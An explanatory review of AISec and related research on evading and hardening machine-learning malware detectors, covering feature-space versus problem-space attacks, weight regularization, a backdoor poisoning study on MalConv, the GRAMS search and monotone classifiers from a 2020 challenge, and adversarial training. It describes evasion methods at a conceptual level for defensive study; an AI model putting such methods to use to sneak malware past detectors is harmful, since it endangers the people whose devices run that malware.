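# AISec research on evading and hardening machine-learning malware detectors

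## What does it take to evade a malware detector?

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices run it, for instance by stealing data or locking files for ransom. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are patterns that analysts extract from known samples. Extracting these patterns is slow, and there is a lot of malware to analyze. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a Kaspersky count of 33.4 million unique malicious files in 2020. A malware author can also defeat a signature by encrypting or repacking the file. Machine-learning detectors instead learn from collections of malicious and benign files, and they can flag samples that no analyst has examined. But a malware author can change a malicious file so that such a detector labels it benign while the program still does harm. Researchers call this an evasion attack when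 the change comes after the detector is trained.

One venue for this research is the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec), which began in 2008 and meets every year alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. Its papers on the subject include Corona and colleagues (2014) on malicious JavaScript in PDF files, Russu and colleagues (2016) on classifiers that are harder to evade, Verwer and colleagues (2020) on a public challenge in robust malware detection, and Gibert and colleagues (2023) on detectors with provable guarantees. Malware has since become less prominent there. The proceedings from ACM (2023) contain four papers on malware and an early paper on hijacking applications built on language models. The list of accepted papers for AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) includes none on evading malware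 detectors. At AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026), both distinguished paper awards and both runner-up places went to work on language models and AI agents, though the call for papers still lists malware identification.

### From a file to a score

A detector first turns a file into numbers. A static detector computes these from the file's contents without running it, while a dynamic detector runs the program and records its behavior. He, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* that static methods are more common because they are faster and safer.

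The numbers depend on the type of file. Drebin, a much-studied detector for Android apps, checks whether an app contains each item on a long list of hardware components, requested permissions, network addresses and API calls (requests to functions of the operating system). The result is a feature vector, with a 1 for each item present and a 0 for each item absent. Drebin's model, a linear support vector machine, gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of those present. Hidost, a detector for PDF files, takes its features from the document's internal tree of objects. MalConv takes the raw bytes of a Windows program, typically up to about two million, rather than a list of features. Its neural network learns during training which byte patterns matter.

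Li and colleagues describe all such designs with one formula. A function φ extracts the features, and a classification function turns them into a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the file is malicious. The detector labels the file malicious if the score reaches a threshold τ. Training adjusts the model to minimize its average loss, which measures how far its scores are from the correct labels.

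For example, suppose an invented detector has five yes/no features. It adds up the weights without rescaling the total to between 0 and 1, and labels an app malicious if the total is 4 or more.

| Feature | Weight | Value in the malicious app |
|---|---|---|
| A: requests permission to send text messages | +1 | 1 |
| B: calls the function that sends text messages | +1 | 1 |
| C: calls the function that reads the phone's device ID | +3 | 1 |
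| D: has a map screen that shows the phone's position | −2 | 0 |
| E: requests permission to read the phone's location | +1 | 0 |

The malicious app secretly sends messages to expensive numbers and reports the device ID to its author. Its vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and its total is 5, so the detector flags it. A benign messaging app with the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) totals 2 and passes. D has a negative weight because, in this detector's training data, map screens appeared mostly in benign apps.

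### Evasion as constrained optimization

Let x be a malicious file, and let S(x) be the set of files that an attacker can make from x without breaking what it does. The attacker looks for the

x′ in S(x) that maximizes L(f(φ(x′)), malicious),

where f is the trained model and L is its loss when the correct answer is "malicious". With the common logarithmic loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to "malicious". Raising the loss therefore means lowering p, and the attack succeeds once p drops below τ. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) sets up attacks on Windows programs in this way, with the permitted changes as a discrete set.

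Without S(x), evasion would be trivial, because the attacker could submit any harmless program that the detector labels benign. S(x) makes the problem difficult, and there may be no solution. *Phantomware* (2026) defines a feasible evasion set for each pair of malware sample and detector, and notes that when this set is empty, no attack algorithm can produce an evading file. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the set is empty than a proof would be, because the search may have missed a file that would have worked. A better search over the same permitted changes could therefore find a higher evasion rate (the share of malicious samples that the detector labels benign) than a study reports.

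How well an attacker can search depends partly on their access to the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights, and can calculate which features to change. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit files and watch the response, or knows nothing about the detector's internals.

Unlike evasion, which leaves the detector unchanged, poisoning attacks corrupt the data it learns from. In *Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (AISec 2023), D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues targeted the updates in which vendors retrain a detector on newly collected files. They planted a backdoor that made the network label any file with a secret trigger as benign, while it worked normally on other files. When the attacker knew the model fully, 32 poisoned samples in an updating dataset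 of 32,000 were enough for a backdoor that worked every time. In tests on MalConv, the network missed all 4,000 malware samples that carried the trigger.

That trigger was a pattern in the network's internal features, which many different byte sequences can produce. When the trigger was a fixed string of bytes instead, MalConv did not properly learn it at any poisoning rate unless the attacker could also falsify labels in the training data. Poisoning therefore requires some way to influence the vendor's training process, while evasion requires only a file and a trained detector.

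### How malware differs from images

The same optimization problem occurs in image recognition, where an attacker alters pixels so that a model mislabels a picture. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes the typical assumption that the altered picture stays within a small distance ε of the original, so that a person won't notice the change. Nobody looks at a program's bytes that way, so a malware author can add a lot of material.

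A malware author cannot change a program as freely as an image, which remains an image whatever value from 0 to 255 each pixel takes. *Tarallo* (2025), a study of attacks on detectors that use sequences of API calls, points out that not every point in feature space corresponds to a valid program. Li and colleagues give the example of an Android app, which must declare the permissions it uses in a file called the manifest. Deleting one of them causes an error when the app runs. They also note that malware detection has no standard set of features comparable to pixels. Attackers and defenders each choose their own way of representing a file, so attackers can exploit whatever the defender's features leave out.

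### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, supplied the terms that later work uses for this gap. The problem space contains real objects, here files, and the feature space contains vectors. In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the detector label φ(x) + δ benign, where φ(x) is the feature vector of file x. The perturbation must follow a set of rules, Ω, about which features may change and how, but the attack never produces a file. In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a sequence of edits T such that the edited file T(x) still works and the detector labels it benign.

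The feature-space problem is easier to solve, but an attacker who solves it first must still build a file that has the resulting vector. For software, φ typically can't be inverted, since many files share one vector and some vectors belong to no file. Attackers of image classifiers don't need to invert φ because it is differentiable there, so they can compute how each pixel affects the score and change the pixels directly. For software, φ is typically not differentiable either. Pierazzi and colleagues, following earlier authors, call this difficulty the inverse feature-mapping problem.

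In the five-feature example, suppose the attacker must keep B and C, because the fraud depends on them, but can set the other features freely. The best choice is to drop A and add D, which gives (0, 1, 1, 1, 0) and a total of 2, well under the threshold. But no working version of the malware has this vector. Android does not let an app send messages without the permission in A, so the app would evade the detector but be unable to commit the fraud.

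Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real attack. The first, available transformations, covers the edits that the attacker can make automatically. Many attacks on Android detectors only add features, since removing code risks breaking the malware. The second, preserved semantics, requires that the edited file still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so the definition requires both files to give the same results on a suite of tests. The third, plausibility, requires that the file look ordinary to a human analyst, which is hard to check by machine. The last, robustness to preprocessing, requires that the edited file be left unchanged by any cleaning that a defender is expected to apply before passing it to the model, such as removing code that never runs.

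Several earlier attacks don't meet every requirement on this list. Grosse and colleagues changed only the manifest of Android apps. The apps kept working, but a defender can undo the attack by detecting permissions that an app requests but never uses. Yang and colleagues made deeper edits that may change what the program does. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest this as one reason so many of the edited apps failed.

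Cleaning has a drawback for defenders too. D'Onghia and colleagues discuss a proposal to blank out every part of a Windows program that does not contain code. This would remove anything an attacker had appended there, but also evidence of malware, because ordinary malware often hides its code in compressed or encrypted form in unusual parts of the file.

The four conditions have changed little. The journal version of the paper, by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, replaces robustness to preprocessing with "absent artifacts" and adds experiments on adversarial training, in which a detector learns from attacked samples. *REPLICANT* (2026), on evading and hardening Android detectors, still uses the original four as its criteria.

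### Side-effect features

Even an attacker who respects all four conditions rarely gets exactly the intended vector. Inserted code needs valid parameters and supporting libraries, and merging it into the host program may force changes of name. These extras can switch on features that the attacker never meant to touch. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as a vector η, so that the real file has the features

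φ(T(x)) = φ(x) + δ + η.

Suppose the attacker in the example leaves A in place and only adds features. Adding D alone would give (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), a total of 3 and a benign label. However, a map screen that shows the phone's position needs permission to read the location. The working app therefore also has E, which raises its total to 4, and the detector flags it.

| Vector (A, B, C, D, E) | Total | Label | Can working malware have it? |
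|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the original | 5 | malicious | yes |
| (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), the ideal if A can go | 2 | benign | no, sending messages requires A |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), the ideal if the attacker only adds | 3 | benign | no, the map screen requires E |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the real file | 4 | malicious | yes |

The only remaining option, adding E without D, raises the total to 6. Every working version of this malware therefore scores at least 4, and its feasible evasion set is empty, even though two attacks succeed in feature space.

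Side effects can also help the attacker. If E had a weight of −1, the real file would total 2 and pass more easily than the vector the attacker had aimed for. With real software, the attacker usually cannot predict side effects because the same inserted code can have different ones in different programs, so the search becomes partly trial and error. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish a problem-driven search, which starts with random edits and learns from the results, from a gradient-driven search, which uses an approximate inverse of φ to choose edits that should lower the score.

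They also prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the rules Ω. They prove that this condition is sufficient if the attacker can also realize every perturbation that Ω permits, exactly and with no side effects. An image attacker who can set each pixel independently can do this, but the malware author in the example cannot, because no edit adds D alone.

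The first result is the valuable one for a defender because a proof that no permitted change to the vector can flip the label also covers every real file, without anyone having to build those files to check. This holds only if Ω includes every change that real edits can cause, including side effects. If the defender assumes that E never changes, the proof covers the wrong set of files. Experiments that attack only vectors tend to err in the other direction. They include successes that no working program could reproduce, which can make a detector look weaker than it is.

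An attack can also fail after it produces a file, because the file may not run properly. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on Android detectors, describes preserving an app's behavior as "far from being solved", although earlier papers gave the opposite impression. It also rates the side effects of earlier methods as high for attacks that insert code in large pieces and low for finer-grained ones.

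## Can the choice of features and regularization make a detector harder to evade?

A defender decides what a detector measures and how heavily it relies on each measurement. AISec papers from 2014 and 2016 examined these decisions, and both used malicious PDF files as a test case. PDF files were among the main carriers of malware in the early 2010s, before Office documents replaced them. Attackers can also easily insert extra material into a PDF.

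### Features that added material cannot dilute

A PDF file can contain JavaScript code, which the reader application runs when someone opens the document. Malicious scripts use this to exploit flaws in the reader. Attackers can disguise a script's text, for instance by storing code as strings that become instructions only when the script runs. *Lux0R* (Corona, Maiorca and colleagues, 2014) instead bases detection on API references, which are the functions, objects, constants, attributes and keywords that the application's JavaScript interface recognizes. An attacker can rename a script's own variables, but not the functions that the reader provides.

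Lux0R uses machine learning to select the references that characterize malicious code. Corona and colleagues intended this selection to be "secure by design" against mimicry, in which an attacker adds material typical of benign files until the malicious file resembles them. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, adopted the same approach and kept only references with higher values in malicious files than in benign ones. If an attacker adds a typically benign reference that was not kept, the feature vector stays the same. Adding a reference that was kept tends to make the file look more malicious, so the attacker would need to remove references, which may break the exploit.

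Corona and colleagues reported excellent accuracy, even on files that exploited vulnerabilities absent from the training data, and they tested the detector against additive mimicry attacks. *Detection of malicious scripting code through discriminant and adversary-aware API analysis* (Maiorca, Russu and colleagues, 2017) describes a larger set of tests by some of the same researchers. They collected 17,826 PDF files containing JavaScript, 12,592 malicious and 5,234 benign. Their system ran each script in a monitored environment and counted its uses of 3,272 API references. They kept the 100 references whose frequency differed most between malicious and benign files. Unlike the rule that Russu describes, this one can also select references that are more common in benign files, and an attacker can add those to a malicious file.

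In a feature-space attack that simulated mimicry, Maiorca and colleagues added the API counts of benign files to the vectors of malicious ones and removed nothing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, proved "considerably vulnerable". A combined detector resisted the attack much better. It used a third model to merge the forest's output with that of a model trained only on benign files, which flags anything unlike them. This detector still flagged malicious files padded with benign calls as unusual, although the forest alone would have passed them. But the attack did not use the combined detector's scores, so the test does not show how well the detector resists an attacker who searches for its weak points.

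The same attack was far more effective on Flash files, where malicious and benign scripts use more similar API calls. The protection a set of features gives therefore depends on the file format.

### Why a penalty on the weights resists attack

Earlier defenses often simulated attacks during training or modeled the attacker and defender as players in a game, which made training slow. In *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) tried to protect an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), the type of model that Drebin uses, by adjusting its settings. They mainly used regularization, a penalty on the model's weights during training.

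A linear detector gives a file x the score g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The label y is +1 for malicious training samples and −1 for benign ones. An SVM minimizes the sum of hinge losses, max(0, 1 − y g(x)). This loss is zero for a sample well on the correct side of the boundary and rises steadily as the sample moves toward the wrong side.

Now imagine an attacker who can shift each training sample xᵢ by an amount uᵢ, as long as the sizes of all the shifts add up to no more than c. "Size" here means a norm, such as the sum of the absolute changes. The worst-case loss follows in three steps:

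1. A shift uᵢ changes the score by w·uᵢ. The largest change that a shift of size 1 can cause is, by definition, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*. The score therefore changes by at most ‖w‖\* times the size of uᵢ.
2. The hinge loss never rises by more than the score changes. Over all samples, the total loss therefore rises by at most c‖w‖\*.
3. The attacker can reach this maximum by spending the whole budget on one misclassified sample. If no linear detector classifies the training data perfectly, there is always such a sample.

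The result is

worst-case loss = ordinary loss + c‖w‖\*.

Training against this attacker is therefore the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. Russu takes the theorem from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, who proved it in 2009.

The right penalty depends on the attack, because it is the dual of the norm that measures the attacker's changes. A dense attack changes many features slightly, and is naturally measured by ordinary straight-line distance. That norm is its own dual, so the matching penalty is the one a standard SVM already uses. A sparse attack changes a few features a lot, and is naturally measured by the sum of the absolute changes. The dual of that norm is the infinity norm, which is the largest absolute weight. Russu and colleagues recommend the infinity-norm penalty against malware authors, who usually want to make few edits. It tends to spread the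 weights evenly, because only lowering the largest weight reduces the penalty.

For example, suppose two detectors each give a malicious file a score of +3 and flag any file that scores 0 or higher. The attacker can add any of five features that both detectors associate with benign files. The first detector gives these features weights of −4, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and the second gives each a weight of −1.

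| Features added, heaviest first | Score with uneven weights | Score with even weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1.25 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.75 | −1 |
| 5 | −2 | −2 |

Adding one feature is enough to evade the detector with uneven weights, while evading the one with even weights takes four. The absolute weights add up to 5 in both detectors, so a penalty on their sum would be the same for both. The infinity-norm penalty, which is the largest absolute weight, is 4 for the uneven detector and 1 for the even one.

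The example assumes that the attacker can add every feature equally easily. If no working version of the malware could include the feature with weight −4, the other four would lower the score only to 2, and the uneven detector would be safer. A defender who knows which features are hard to fake has a reason to rely on them more.

The theorem also assumes an attacker who can change both benign and malicious training samples, whereas a real evasion attack changes only malicious files, after training.

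### Enclosing the benign files

Russu and colleagues also partly corrected this mismatch by penalizing missed malware and false alarms unequally during training. They cite a result by Katsumata and Takeda that varying the penalty for each error is equivalent to letting the imagined attacker change some samples more than others. In a linear detector, a higher penalty for missed malware moves the boundary away from the malicious samples. An attacker must then change a sample more to evade detection, but the detector can misclassify more benign files.

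A linear boundary leaves the benign side open, so a file can be very different from every benign training sample and still pass. A kernel SVM can close off that region. It scores a file by its similarity to the training samples:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

The kernel k measures how similar two files are, and the kernels considered here fall from 1 toward 0 as the files become less alike. The coefficients αᵢ are positive for malicious samples and negative for benign ones. For a file far from all the training data, every similarity is close to 0, so the score approaches b. If b is negative, an attacker can evade the detector just by making a file unlike any known malware. If b is zero or positive, the detector flags unfamiliar files, so an attacker has to imitate benign ones.

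Russu and colleagues recommend two kernels that differ in how they measure distance. The RBF kernel uses the sum of squared differences between feature values, and the Laplacian kernel uses the sum of absolute differences. If the features are raw counts and an attacker adds ten calls to one function, the altered file's distance from the original is 100 with the RBF kernel and 10 with the Laplacian kernel. The file therefore stays more similar to the original malware with the Laplacian kernel, which is why they recommend that kernel against sparse attacks. The two kernels are identical for features that are only 0 or 1, because squaring a difference of 0 or 1 doesn't change it.

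Russu supports the choice of kernel with an upper bound on how far an attack can lower the score. The derivation treats every αᵢ as positive, but benign samples have negative ones, so the bound can fail and the argument is better read as an intuition. Russu also reasons that a *lower* penalty for errors on malicious samples could help a kernel SVM by limiting those samples' coefficients, but concludes that the best balance depends on the data.

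### Results on spam and PDF files

Russu's thesis tests these measures as the attacker's budget grows. In the spam test, the features recorded which of 200 words an email contained, and the attacker could add or remove words. Each detector's threshold allowed 1% false alarms. The infinity-norm SVM kept detecting spam much better than the standard SVM as the number of changed words rose. Unequal costs improved detection only a little. On images of handwritten digits, the infinity-norm SVM was again better against sparse attacks, but the standard SVM was better against dense ones, as the theory predicts.

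In the PDF tests, Russu used the 17,826 files described above and allowed the attacker only to add API calls. Among the linear detectors, the infinity-norm SVM was again the most secure. Russu also measured how evenly the weights were spread in each detector by dividing the average absolute weight by the largest. In the example above, this is 25% for the uneven detector and 100% for the even one.

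| Penalty | PDF: weights equal to zero | PDF: evenness | Spam: weights equal to zero | Spam: evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SVM | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
| Infinity norm | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| Sum of absolute weights | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Octagonal | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |

The octagonal penalty combines the two above it. It is meant for devices with little memory or computing power, because a detector that ignores most features needs less of both. On PDF files, the detector trained with this penalty was more secure than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even. Russu explains that the measure of evenness covers both additions and removals, while this attacker could only add. Against an additive attack, only the negative weights of a linear detector matter.

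Russu also tested Laplacian-kernel detectors on PDF files, again at a 1% false-alarm rate. Unequal costs clearly improved detection under attack, and helped more than giving the two classes different kernel settings. The test did not include the RBF kernel, so it does not show how much the Laplacian kernel contributed. Russu chose the settings by simulating attacks on part of the training data, but found this computationally demanding, so tuning brought back some of the computation that the method was meant to avoid.

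### Bounding the weights of Drebin

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied the idea to Drebin. They kept its standard SVM training but set a lower and an upper bound on every weight. This has essentially the same effect as adding an infinity-norm penalty. It also lets a defender set tighter bounds for features that are easier to manipulate, though in the experiments they used one pair of bounds for all features.

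The dataset had 121,329 benign apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, Demontis and colleagues trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. Their strongest attack, which was white-box, went through the features from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, adding those with negative weights and, in one version, removing those with positive weights. It never removed anything from the manifest.

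At a 1% false-alarm rate, two changes reduced standard Drebin's detection rate to 60%, while the hardened version took 15 changes to fall to the same rate. The hardened version's largest absolute weight averaged 0.5, compared with about 2.5 for the standard version, so a single change could have much less effect. Demontis and colleagues describe the improvement as about tenfold, although an increase from 2 changes to 15 is 7.5-fold.

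On unmodified apps, the hardened detector caught slightly less malware than standard Drebin at the same false-alarm rate. Demontis and colleagues had chosen the bounds to keep this loss low, giving much more importance to accuracy on unmodified apps than to security under attack. They also trained a hardened version on manifest features alone, because an attacker cannot safely remove those, but it detected significantly less malware even without an attack. Another drawback is that evenly spread weights require the detector to use many features, some of them redundant.

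It is unclear how difficult it would be for an attacker to make 15 changes. Demontis and colleagues consider added permissions harmless to an app's existing functions, so an attacker could easily add several. Changing code that runs is harder, but their white-box attack changed only feature vectors, so they did not measure that difficulty. These results come from papers published between 2014 and 2017, and the detection rates may not hold for current malware.

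Spreading weight more evenly across features forces an attacker to make more changes, but it does not rule out evasion. In the example, both detectors score the file −2 once the attacker has added all five features. Demontis and colleagues found a similar limit with a mimicry attack, in which the attacker knew the features but not the trained detector. After many changes, the vectors of malicious apps were so close to those of benign apps that no learning method could have separated them well. They suggest designing features that are harder to manipulate.

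If a detector has no negative weights, an attacker who can only add features can never lower its score. Such a detector is a simple monotone classifier, but it cannot count any feature as evidence that a file is benign.

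## What did the 2020 robust malware detection challenge show about training against attacks?

The Robust Malware Detection Challenge, held at a workshop of the KDD data-mining conference in 2019, compared monotone classifiers with detectors adversarially trained on attacked samples. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, AISec 2020) describes the contest and the winning entry. Two of the paper's six authors organized the challenge, and the other four won it.

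### An attack track and a defense track

The dataset described 34,200 Windows programs with 22,761 yes/no features, one for each API call that a program might include. Teams trained their detectors on 15,200 malicious and 15,200 benign programs, and attackers started from another 3,800 malicious ones. The organizers shared only the feature vectors, not the programs, according to their instructions, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Robust Malware Detection Challenge*. Every entry in the attack track was therefore a feature-space attack.

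Attackers could add API calls but not remove any. The organizers didn't have the programs' source code, so they could not tell whether removing a call would break the malware, and they assumed that adding one would not. Nine teams entered four attacks and five defenses. The organizers ran every attack against every defense, and no team knew what it would face. They ranked defenses by F1 score under the strongest attack, and attacks by their lowest evasion rate against any defense. F1 combines missed malware and false alarms into one number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

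### Training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training chooses the model's parameters θ, such as its weights, to minimize the average loss on the worst version of each training file that an attacker could produce, rather than on the file itself:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ].

Here x is a file's feature vector, y is its correct label, and f is the model with parameters θ. In the challenge, S(x) for a malicious program contains every vector that keeps all of the program's API calls and may add others. For a benign program, S(x) contains only x, because the organizers assumed that authors of benign software don't want detectors to flag it.

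The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum adjusts the model to resist that attack. Each training step runs the attack on a small batch of malicious samples and updates the model on the results. The attack has to run again for each batch because the model has changed. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) had already set up malware detection this way, and the challenge's software followed its method.

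For a linear SVM, a penalty on the weights can replace the inner maximum, which is the step in training that finds the version of a program with the highest loss. Neural networks have no equivalent penalty, so their training relies on a search for that version. The search may miss it because an attacker can add any combination of the API calls a program lacks, and a program that lacks 20,000 of them has 2^20,000 possible versions.

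### Searching over yes/no features

The gradient measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each input, but a yes/no feature cannot change by a tiny amount. An attacker can treat the feature as if it could take any value between 0 and 1, follow the gradient and round the result, but rounding can erase the improvement or leave the file with a higher maliciousness score than it started with. Suppose the score is 3 when a feature is at 0, falls to 2.5 at 0.5, and then rises to 4 at 1. Judging by the gradient at 0, the attacker should add the feature, and the score is lowest at 0.5. But rounding down returns the score to 3, and rounding up raises it to 4.

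Another option is to add one feature at a time and recalculate the gradient after each step. This avoids rounding, but a good attack can take hundreds of changes, and training must repeat the search for every batch.

The winning method, GRAMS (greedy random accelerated multi-bit search), uses the gradient only to rank possible changes. It then checks the loss on a real yes/no vector:

1. Rank the possible changes to the current vector by gradient and select the k most promising, starting with k = 8. The search can undo its own additions but never removes a feature of the original malware.
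2. Make all k changes at once and calculate the model's loss on the new vector.
3. If the loss has risen, keep the new vector and double k. Otherwise, go back to the previous vector and halve k.
4. Stop when even a single change fails to raise the loss.

Doubling k lets the search make hundreds of changes in a few steps. The search can still get stuck at a vector where the top-ranked change does not help but some other combination would. The team therefore added random jumps to the version it used to train its defense. The version it used for its attack entry also restarted ten times from vectors that resembled benign programs.

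In the team's own tests, the quality of the search mattered greatly in both training and evaluation. A model trained against BGA, an earlier gradient-based search over yes/no vectors, missed 19.9% of malware under an attack that follows the gradient and rounds the result, but 90.8% under GRAMS with restarts. A model trained against GRAMS with random jumps missed 16.0% under GRAMS with restarts.

### Results of the challenge

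The organizers also ran three existing white-box attacks against each defense. The table gives evasion rates, along with the F1 score on unmodified files.

| Detector | No attack | Worst of three white-box attacks | GRAMS attack | Two generative attacks | Elastic-net attack | F1, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.9% | 99.9% | 93.9% | 94.2%, 100% | 84.7% | 0.913 |
| GRAMS | 8.0% | 9.7% | 4.7% | 0%, 0% | 2.6% | 0.905 |
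| AME-AT (a mixture of models) | 5.8% | 6.3% | 44.3% | 0%, 0% | 29.6% | 0.919 |
| Random choice among models | 6.8% | 8.5% | 27.2% | 0%, 0% | 6.2% | 0.918 |
| NNWC (monotone) | 10.8% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 0%, 0% | 2.8% | 0.880 |
| NNNN (monotone) | 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 0%, 0% | 1.6% | 0.883 |

The white-box attacks evaded the undefended model about 99.9% of the time and the GRAMS-trained model at most 9.7% of the time. The GRAMS-trained model missed 8.0% of malware even without an attack, so the attacks added very little. However, the worst case is higher than 9.7%, since the team's own search had reached 16.0% against a similar model. The AME-AT results show more clearly that white-box attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. Those attacks evaded AME-AT at most 6.3% of the time with full access to it, while GRAMS evaded it 44.3% of the time without any knowledge of the model.

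The two generative attacks, in which a neural network learned to produce the altered vectors, evaded the undefended model 94.2% and 100% of the time but never evaded a defended one. Verwer and colleagues infer that an attacker facing an unknown detector should practice on a defended model. An undefended model may accept very odd vectors as benign, such as one with every API call present, that a model trained with any defense quickly learns to reject.

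The generative attacks did worse against the defenses than unmodified malware, which would have won the attack track. Its lowest evasion rate was 5.4%, compared with 2.0% for the winning attack, GRAMS. The scoring rule therefore rewarded caution against the strictest detector more than skill at changing a detector's verdict.

The table above leaves out one row of the published evasion table because it appears to be an error. The row is for a model trained against rFGSM, the attack that follows the gradient and rounds. Seven of its eight figures are identical to those for AME-AT, including an evasion rate of 6.3% under one white-box attack. But the published F1 scores under that attack are 0.917 for AME-AT and 0.604 for the rFGSM model. A score of 0.604 implies that the model missed about half of the malware, far more than 6.3%.

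### Why additions cannot help against a monotone detector

NNNN and NNWC are neural networks without negative weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a function that never falls as its input rises. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower any of the layer's outputs. The same holds for the next layer, and so on up to the maliciousness score f. Now let x be a malicious file that the detector flags, and let x′ be the same file with features added. Every feature of x′ is at least as large as in x, so

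f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold, and the detector flags x′ too.

This holds no matter how many features the attacker adds or how well the attacker knows the model. It also holds for side-effect features, provided they are additions, so the defender does not have to predict them. The proof does not cover malware that the detector already misses without modification. NNNN missed 5.4% of malware, both unmodified and under each white-box attack. The submitted attacks evaded it less often, because their additions pushed some of the missed samples over the detection threshold.

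The drawback is a lower F1 score on unmodified files, 0.883 for NNNN compared with 0.905 for GRAMS. NNNN missed less malware than GRAMS, so its lower score comes from false alarms. The published figures imply that NNNN raised about 20 false alarms for every 100 malicious files tested, while GRAMS raised about 11.

The five-feature detector from the first section shows why this happens. A taxi app that reads the device ID (+3), has a map screen (−2) and requests the phone's location (+1) totals 2 and passes. Without negative weights, the map screen counts for 0 at best, so the total rises to 4 and the detector flags the app.

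The organizers declared GRAMS and NNNN joint winners of the defense track. Verwer and colleagues suggest that NNNN might be better in real use, because adversarial training gives no guarantee against untried attacks.

### When adversarial training works

The challenge tested neural networks on a single set of features. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues trained more than 1,000 Android detectors to find out what makes adversarial training succeed, in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024, revised November 2025). They compared linear SVMs, decision trees and deep neural networks on two collections of apps. Some detectors used 10,000 features from Drebin, and others used the 379 features of a detector called RAMDA.

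Two of the attacks that Bostani and colleagues used for training, PGD and JSMA, can produce vectors that no real app could have. The other two, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, stay within the limits of real apps. PK-Greedy uses full knowledge of the detector, while EvadeDroid uses none. The researchers then tested the detectors against PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, and counted only the robustness gained over the same model with ordinary training. The table shows some of the results for deep networks.

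| Features | Training attack | Changes allowed | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | PK-Greedy | 50 | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| Drebin | JSMA | 50 | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| Drebin | EvadeDroid | 80 | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| RAMDA | EvadeDroid | 50 | 86.0% | 84.8% |

With Drebin's features, training against a realistic attack helped mainly against that same attack, if at all. With RAMDA's much smaller feature set, training against EvadeDroid protected the network from both attacks. Bostani and colleagues suggest that training can cover more of the weak spots when a detector uses fewer features. They also found that robustness improved when the features altered in training overlapped with those the later attack targeted.

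The effect of training against attacks also depended on the type of model. With Drebin's features, training against PGD lowered the linear SVM's F1 score on unmodified apps from 0.861 to 0.726 when PGD could make 100 changes. The deep network's score did not fall when PGD could make 50. Training against realistic attacks reduced the linear model's accuracy less, but with Drebin's features it also added little robustness.

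Training against a more successful attack did not always produce a better detector. PGD generally finds vectors that the model misclassifies more confidently than those JSMA finds, but training against JSMA made the detector more robust in half of 240 comparisons. This is consistent with the min-max formula, because PGD's worst cases may be vectors that no real app can have.

Individual figures from the study warrant some caution. One decision tree's robust accuracy was 58.1% when training allowed 50 changes, 18.8% at 55 and 49.2% at 60. Bostani and colleagues recommend fixed random seeds over repeated runs in studies this large. Fixed seeds make results reproducible but do not show how much they depend on chance. Repeated runs would be slow, since one pass through the training data with PK-Greedy could take about 15 hours, even with a shortcut that calculates the effects of real edits directly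 on the vectors.

The hardening experiments in *REPLICANT* (August 2026) suggest that training also benefits from varied attacks. They trained seven Android detectors for 15 rounds against one of two white-box attacks. The greedy attack always chose the edit that lowered the detector's score most. The other, REPLICANT, learned by trial and error which edits to make and generated more varied samples. Detectors trained against the greedy attack missed 35.6% of malware under that attack and 62.4% under REPLICANT. Detectors trained against REPLICANT missed 16.3% under the greedy attack and 9.9% under REPLICANT. The average F1 score on unmodified apps in the first month of testing fell from 0.804 to 0.773 after training against the greedy attack and to 0.748 after training against REPLICANT.

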